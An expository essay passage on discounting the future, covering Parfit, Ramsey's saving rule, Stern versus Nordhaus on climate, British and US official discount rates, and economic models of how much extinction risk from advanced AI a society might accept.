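Parfit has two answers to this. The first is that concern for kin should level off, while a constant discount rate gives each later generation less weight than the one before. It may be natural to care more about our children than our grandchildren, but it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more to us than the sixteenth. He also thinks that partiality does not extend to inflicting grave harm. If the US government expected fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, it could not justify moving the test to the Indian Ocean on the ground that the dead would be foreigners.

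Partiality might therefore justify spending more on the next generation's schools than on a distant generation's, but it is a much weaker excuse for pollution that will kill people in 200 years.

### How much would the present have to save?

Ramsey calculated how much people should save if they give future enjoyment the same weight as present enjoyment. Under his rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment from an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest enjoyment attainable, which he called Bliss. In his illustration, a family has £500 a year. If it spends £200, it gets 3 units of enjoyment, compared with 8 at Bliss, and an extra pound of spending would add about 1/60 of a unit. It should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, which equals the gap. Ramsey acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

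The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives a simpler model, in which output is proportional to capital and capital earns 5% a year. The best share of income to save is then (5% − ρ)/(η × 5%). With ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, that share is 98%, however poor the society is.

A policy of saving 98% is indefensible. The objection that it demands too much is also stronger here than against utilitarian duties to the poor because, as Greaves points out, the sacrifice would benefit people who will be richer than us anyway.

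But raising ρ is not an especially good remedy. In the same model, raising ρ from 0.1% to 1.5% lowers the saving rate only to 70%. Leaving ρ at 0.1% and raising η from 1 to 2 lowers it to 49%, because a higher η gives more weight to the savers being poorer than their heirs. The model also leaves out technical progress, which would make later people richer without our help and so reduce what we ought to save.

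Parfit would rather state the limit directly, as a principle that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. Suppose the same sacrifice today could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. Preventing the major one demands nothing extra, so the worry about sacrifice gives us no reason to prevent the minor one instead, though discounting could still lead us to do so.

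### Infinite futures

The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a more technical difficulty in 1960. If the future never ends, the undiscounted sum of wellbeing may be infinite. A world in which every generation has 2 units of wellbeing then has the same infinite total as one in which every generation has 1, although the first is obviously better.

Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that equal treatment of generations conflicts with other conditions that look modest. Suppose we give every endless sequence of generations a numerical score. We require that small changes in wellbeing make only small changes to the score, and that the score rise whenever some generation gains and none loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any score meeting these conditions must favour some generations over others.

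One solution is to compare futures by their running totals instead of giving each a score. If, from some point on, one future's total is always at least as high as another's, the first future is at least as good. This ranks the world of 2s above the world of 1s without discounting, but it doesn't rank pairs of futures whose totals keep overtaking each other.

If the rate of pure time preference is zero, there may be no best policy. Suppose infinitely many generations must share one cake that never spoils. If an extra slice does more for those who have less, any unequal division can be improved by sharing more equally, but an equal division gives everyone nothing.

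These are problems for a general theory of value, but they lend almost no support to the rates economists use. Humanity will probably not last forever, and if the sums converge only with a positive ρ, any positive number will do. Greaves, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, notes that a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year would satisfy the theorems.

### What citizens want

If voters care less about the distant future, a democratic government arguably ought to do so too, whatever philosophers conclude. Parfit replies that this confuses whether a community is right to care less with whether its government may overrule it. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war, a democrat could think that the government must obey without thinking that the war is just.

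This protects the moral argument, but an official with no mandate to overrule citizens still needs to know what they prefer. One way to find out is to ask them to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later.

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked American households to choose between programmes that would save lives at different dates. In the median answers, one life today was worth about 45 lives in a hundred years, a discount rate of nearly 4% a year. But Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, found that the answers depended heavily on the wording. People who chose between programmes appeared to discount steeply, whereas most people who directly compared a death now with a death in the future judged them equally bad.

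The question about life-saving programmes may measure more than time preference. Someone who prefers to save lives today may doubt that the later programme will ever happen, or expect that medicine will by then save those people without it. Parfit wanted to count these considerations separately. The democratic argument therefore depends on an uncertain premise, that most citizens think later lives matter less.

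### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over discounting concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, favoured a slower start. Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, which she gives as 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

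Stern's inputs were ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%. Strictly, the 0.1% is an allowance for human extinction rather than pure time preference. The inputs usually given for Nordhaus's later work are ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which give r = 5.5%. The table applies both sets to $1 million of climate damage in a hundred years, then changes Stern's inputs to Nordhaus's a few at a time.

| Inputs | r | Value today |
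|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's g | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's η | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's ρ | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's η and g | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus's | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern's value for the damage is about 53 times Nordhaus's. Their discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, of which ρ accounts for 1.4, or about a third, and η and g together account for the other 2.7. If Nordhaus had accepted Ramsey's and Parfit's whole case and cut ρ to 0.1%, he would still have valued the damage at only $18,000.

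Stern and Nordhaus used different numbers because they disagreed about method. Stern chose ρ and η largely by ethical reasoning and calculated r from them, while Nordhaus wanted r to match the returns that people actually earn on investments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nordhaus set ρ at 3% and η at 1 in 1994, which makes r 5% if growth is 2%. He later halved ρ and doubled η, and r hardly changed. For someone trying to match market returns, the split between ρ and η matters much less than the value of r.

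There is a good argument for considering market returns. If money can earn 5% elsewhere, a project that returns 2% is a poor way to help our descendants, who would gain more if we invested the money and left them the proceeds. But Greaves points out that a climate project that returns 2% may be worse than another investment and still be better than spending the money on ourselves. The argument for the alternative investment works only if somebody will actually make it.

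Market returns are also a doubtful guide to how much future people matter. They reflect the choices of people alive now, mostly about their own consumption. They leave out costs that investors impose on others, which is a serious omission for carbon emissions.

Nordhaus's η also raises an ethical question. Beard and Kaczmarek quote an exchange in which Stern and his co-author Chris Taylor asked what a high η would mean for inequality today. If η is 3 and one person has five times as much as another, a dollar does 5³ = 125 times as much good for the poorer person, so a transfer would be worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money was lost along the way. With Nordhaus's η of 2, it would be worthwhile with a loss of up to 96%. Few people who use such a value to justify modest climate spending also call for redistribution on that scale.

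Stern's η of 1 also has an awkward consequence, the 98% saving rate. A higher η does not always favour delay. If the victims of climate change turn out to be poorer than the people who would pay to prevent it, a higher η gives the victims' losses more weight. The standard formula leaves this out because it uses only average consumption.

### The rates governments use

Official rates mix the two methods. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* records that the British government's standard rate was still 3.5% after inflation in February 2026. This rate combined ρ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2% with a further 1% for the risk of catastrophe. In November, the University of York (2026) reported that the government had since cut the rate to 3% and confirmed the change in its autumn Budget.

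The cut followed an independent review for the Treasury. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept ρ at 0.5%, though they noted that good evidence on social preferences is scarce. They raised η to 1.25, lowered g to 1.5% to reflect slower growth, and subtracted half a percentage point for the risk of rare economic disasters, which gave a rate of 1.875%. They then compared this with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, slightly over 2%, and settled on 2%.

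The remaining percentage point is for risk, because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least. For projects that do most good in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, Freeman and Groom recommended 1.5% instead. They also wanted the undiscounted benefits of projects that affect later generations to be reported year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. Both the old rate and their proposed rate decline after thirty years.

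The United States has moved in the other direction. In 2023 its Office of Management and Budget set a rate of 2% for appraising regulations. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the office to bring back its 2003 guidance, which uses 3% and 7%. The 7% is the estimated average pre-tax return on private capital, and the 3% is based on what savers had earned on long-term government bonds. Neither rate includes an explicit ρ.

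## Discounting, the far future and existential risk from AI

Over centuries, small differences in ρ have enormous effects. Suppose a government can prevent either one death today or some larger number of deaths in 500 years. If it discounts lives at 0.1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 1.6 deaths then. At 0.5%, the British Treasury's figure for ρ, it counts as much as 12, and at 1% as much as 145. At 5%, it counts as much as 39 billion, nearly five times the number of people now alive.

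### Impatience and extinction

A benefit in 500 years may also deserve less weight because nobody will be there to enjoy it. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that the future good never arrives, for instance because humanity has died out. Stern's 0.1% was a rate of this kind. If h is constant, humanity's chance of surviving t years is exp(−ht). Suppose that each year of its existence is worth v. The year t then contributes v·exp(−ρt)·exp(−ht), and the sum over all future years is

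v/(ρ + h)

If h is 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000 years of v when ρ is zero and 91 years when ρ is 1%. Averting a one-percentage-point chance of extinction now is worth a hundredth as much, which is 10 years of v when ρ is zero and 0.9 years when ρ is 1%.

ρ and h have the same effect in the formula, but h is a fact about the world that people can change. Combining them into a single rate of 1.1% obscures this difference. A treaty on biological weapons, for example, might make future people more likely to exist, though it would not change how much they matter. If the treaty permanently halved h, the value of the future would rise from 1,000 years to 2,000 with ρ at zero, but only from 91 to 95 with ρ at 1%.

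### When nobody knows the right rate

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed handling uncertainty about the right discount rate by averaging the present values under each possible rate, rather than averaging the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Damage of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $7,600 at 5%. The average is $189,000, which is what a single rate of 1.7% would give. Over 500 years the effective rate falls to 1.1%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average. The damage is then worth about $3,450 today, compared with 38 cents at the average rate of 3%.

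Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values gives the opposite result, an effective rate that rises over time. With the same odds, it is 4.3% over 100 years and 4.9% over 500. Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that neither method follows in general from maximising expected wellbeing. She reports that economists have since widely agreed that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they still disagree about why and under what conditions. A government that uses a declining rate may also want to reverse its own plans as their dates approach, a problem also seen in the pigeons.

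Weitzman later applied his method to the opinions of 2,160 economists, who presumably disagreed about ethics as well as growth. Averaging over ethical views is controversial, but if it is legitimate, someone who gives even odds to ρ being zero and ρ being 1% should value the future at about 545 years of v, the average of 1,000 and 91. That is more than half of the future's value on Parfit's view that ρ is zero. The calculation assumes that a year of wellbeing today is worth the same on both views, which is a natural way to compare them but not the only one.

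### A hyperbola without impatience

The same kind of averaging can produce the hyperbola. Peter Sozou showed this in 1998, and Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives a plain account of it. Someone promises you a reward, and there is a constant chance per day that the promise will fail, but you don't know how large it is. Say your beliefs about this hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are likelier than high ones. The chance that the promise survives for D days is then

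∫ (1/k)·exp(−h/k)·exp(−hD) dh = 1/(1 + kD)

with the integral running over every h from zero upwards. This is exactly the hyperbolic discount curve. A promise that has lasted eighty months is probably a safe one, so the next twenty months call for little extra discounting. People do seem to bring such doubts to experiments: according to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, they discount more steeply when an untrustworthy character makes the offer. A hyperbolic curve is therefore no proof of irrationality.

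Preference reversals are harder to excuse. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's chooser should become more patient as time passes and the reward fails to disappear. The earlier chooser, with k = 0.05 per day, plans to wait for $100 in ninety days instead of taking $50 in sixty. If her discounting reflects an unknown hazard, her estimate of it falls from 5% a day to 1.25% by day 60. The $100 is then worth $72.73 to her, so she still waits. Her preference doesn't change in this example, whereas Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons switched.

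Dasgupta and Maskin explain preference reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will come. In their example, a blackbird must choose between watching raspberries and watching more nourishing blackberries, which should ripen later. Either might ripen early, and this chance helps make the blackberries attractive. As time passes and nothing ripens, the chance shrinks. The blackberries lose more expected value than the raspberries because they are the larger reward, and eventually the bird switches to the raspberries. Evolution could have favoured this impulse even though it misleads animals in laboratory experiments, where the delays are fixed.

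Uncertainty about the hazard rate also affects estimates of humanity's survival. If h is known to be 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005%. If 0.1% is only the mean of an exponential distribution like Sozou's, the chance is 9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the possibility that the true hazard is very low, so an estimate of the far future's value depends heavily on the probability assigned to that possibility.

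### Longtermism and the time of perils

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill set out the best-known argument for it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The argument relies on three claims: that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, that the future will probably contain vastly more people than the present, and that we can do things now that would predictably make it better.

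A positive ρ contradicts the claim that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs. A large enough ρ also makes the number of future people nearly irrelevant. If h is 0.1%, the share of the future's value lying more than 500 years ahead falls from 61% when ρ is zero to 0.4% when ρ is 1%. Population growth cannot offset this for long, because a population growing by 1% a year would have more members after 10,000 years than the Earth has atoms. A ρ of 0.1%, however, would only halve the value of the future, which could still leave longtermists with most of what they want.

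The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument without using ρ. In *High Risk, Low Reward* he points out that a high risk of extinction, if it persists, also makes the future less valuable. Longtermists often think the risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts it at about one in six by 2100 (cited in Growiec and Prettner, 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*). If every century is that dangerous, humanity can expect to last about another 550 years. However high this constant risk is, eliminating it for a hundred years would add exactly a hundred years to humanity's expected future, because humanity would afterwards face the same prospects it faces now.

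The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, in which humanity is already advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on safety. The table gives the value, in years of v, of eliminating a one-in-six risk over the next hundred years.

| | Risk stays at one in six per century | Risk then falls to 1 in 100,000 a year |
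|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 100 | about 16,700 |
| ρ = 1% | 9.7 | 10.7 |

With ρ at zero, almost everything depends on whether the risk will fall and how far. With ρ at 1%, this hardly matters.

A fall in existential risk to 1 in 100,000 a year is a lot to expect, but not absurd. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more if the only dangers were natural ones, such as asteroids. The extra danger comes from human technology, and Thorstad is right that longtermists need a reason to expect later generations to control it. Greater wealth could pay for more dangerous machines as well as more safety.

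### Three economic models

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society deciding how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, figures he chose for illustration. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. A higher rate of time preference, ρ, reduces the present value of the extra consumption and of the lost lives in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the decision.

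The decision then depends on how much a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times average yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people grow richer, and society should stop the AI when it reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With η at 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. With η at 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, so society should stop after 4.5 years, at a cumulative risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start the AI, because the limit falls to 5 and the ratio in the United States is already 6.

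In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble on an AI that would either kill everyone or immediately bring unlimited consumption. With η at 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 7%. Wellbeing has a ceiling at that η, so even unlimited consumption adds only a limited amount to it. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 30%.

The discount rate does matter here. Jones subtracts the birth rate from ρ, since births add people who benefit, and sets the result at 1%. Lowering it to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, as a longtermist would expect, if the AI doesn't affect mortality, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI halves mortality.

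The 91% figure assumes that the birth rate stays the same, so halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. Jones also tries a world with a fixed number of births, where doubling lifespans doubles the population, and finds that an undiscounted sum of wellbeing justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. Both versions treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk.

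In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI has taken over and either kills everyone or makes growth far faster. The table shows how much risk of extinction a planner should accept if growth after the takeover is 30%.

| ρ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, η = 1 | The same, η = 1.5 | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, η = 1.5 |
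|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

Growiec and Prettner say that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because they care more about the growth that follows if humanity survives. This is true when η is 1. When η is 1.5, their own figures mostly show the opposite, because growth soon stops adding much to wellbeing and patient people have more to lose. If extinction comes later, less patient people (those with a higher ρ) find it easier to accept.

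Their preferred inputs, η at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, give the limit of 0.28%. That figure also depends on the value of life, which they discuss much less. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of life with their growth rates, ρ and η raises the limit to about 16%. Their case for spending more on AI safety doesn't depend on the lower limit, since a planner who would accept a 16% risk should still spend a lot to reduce it.

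Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine how the risk of extinction affects patience. In their model, each person faces a yearly chance of dying individually and a yearly chance of dying in the extinction of humanity. A selfish person discounts the future for both risks. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts only for extinction if the population is stable, because births then offset individual deaths. They conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it.

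This follows from the model, but they did not test it on people, and they allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. That exception covers the most important cases. With ρ at zero, averting a separate risk of one percentage point today is worth one year of v if h is fixed at 1%, and ten years if h is fixed at 0.1%. But a policy that cut h itself from 1% to 0.1% would raise the value of the future from 100 years of v to 1,000. The paradox therefore applies mainly to dangers that people think they cannot reduce.

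### Does a higher ρ favour faster AI?

Jones mostly compares building AI with never building it, as do Growiec and Prettner. Governments and companies can also wait, and Jones notes that this may be best if the risk can be lowered in the meantime. Suppose AI would double the value of every later year from v to 2v, h is 0.1%, and the risk of launching the AI is small. A year's delay loses v. The future at stake is worth 2v/(ρ + h), so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than (ρ + h)/2. This threshold is 0.05 percentage points with ρ at zero, 0.55 with ρ at 1%, and 2.55 with ρ at 5%.

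So a higher ρ usually favours developing AI quickly over waiting. It also shrinks the benefits of AI, but a short delay only postpones those benefits, while extinction ends them. The effect of ρ is less clear if AI would also protect humanity from other dangers, for instance by designing vaccines, because waiting would then prolong those dangers, which someone with a low ρ also has reason to care about. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could equally increase such dangers by designing pathogens.

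### The next ten years

Reducing extinction risk from AI can be justified even without counting the far future. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people in ten years' time amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Discounted at 5% a year, that is equivalent to 49 million deaths today. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would avert the equivalent of 4.9 million deaths today. Jones uses a value of about $10 million per American life. Even at a hundredth of that value, the programme would be worth $490 billion.

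The 1% is an assumption. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI that range from below 0.01% to above 95%, many of them over longer periods. At 0.01%, the expected deaths fall to 800,000. The argument also holds only if a programme would reduce the risk, which is harder to establish than the arithmetic.

People alive now also have something to gain from AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, and would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives.

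If we count only people alive today, a catastrophe that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, since the two differ by 80 million deaths out of 8 billion. Extinction is far worse only if we also give weight to the people who would have lived afterwards.
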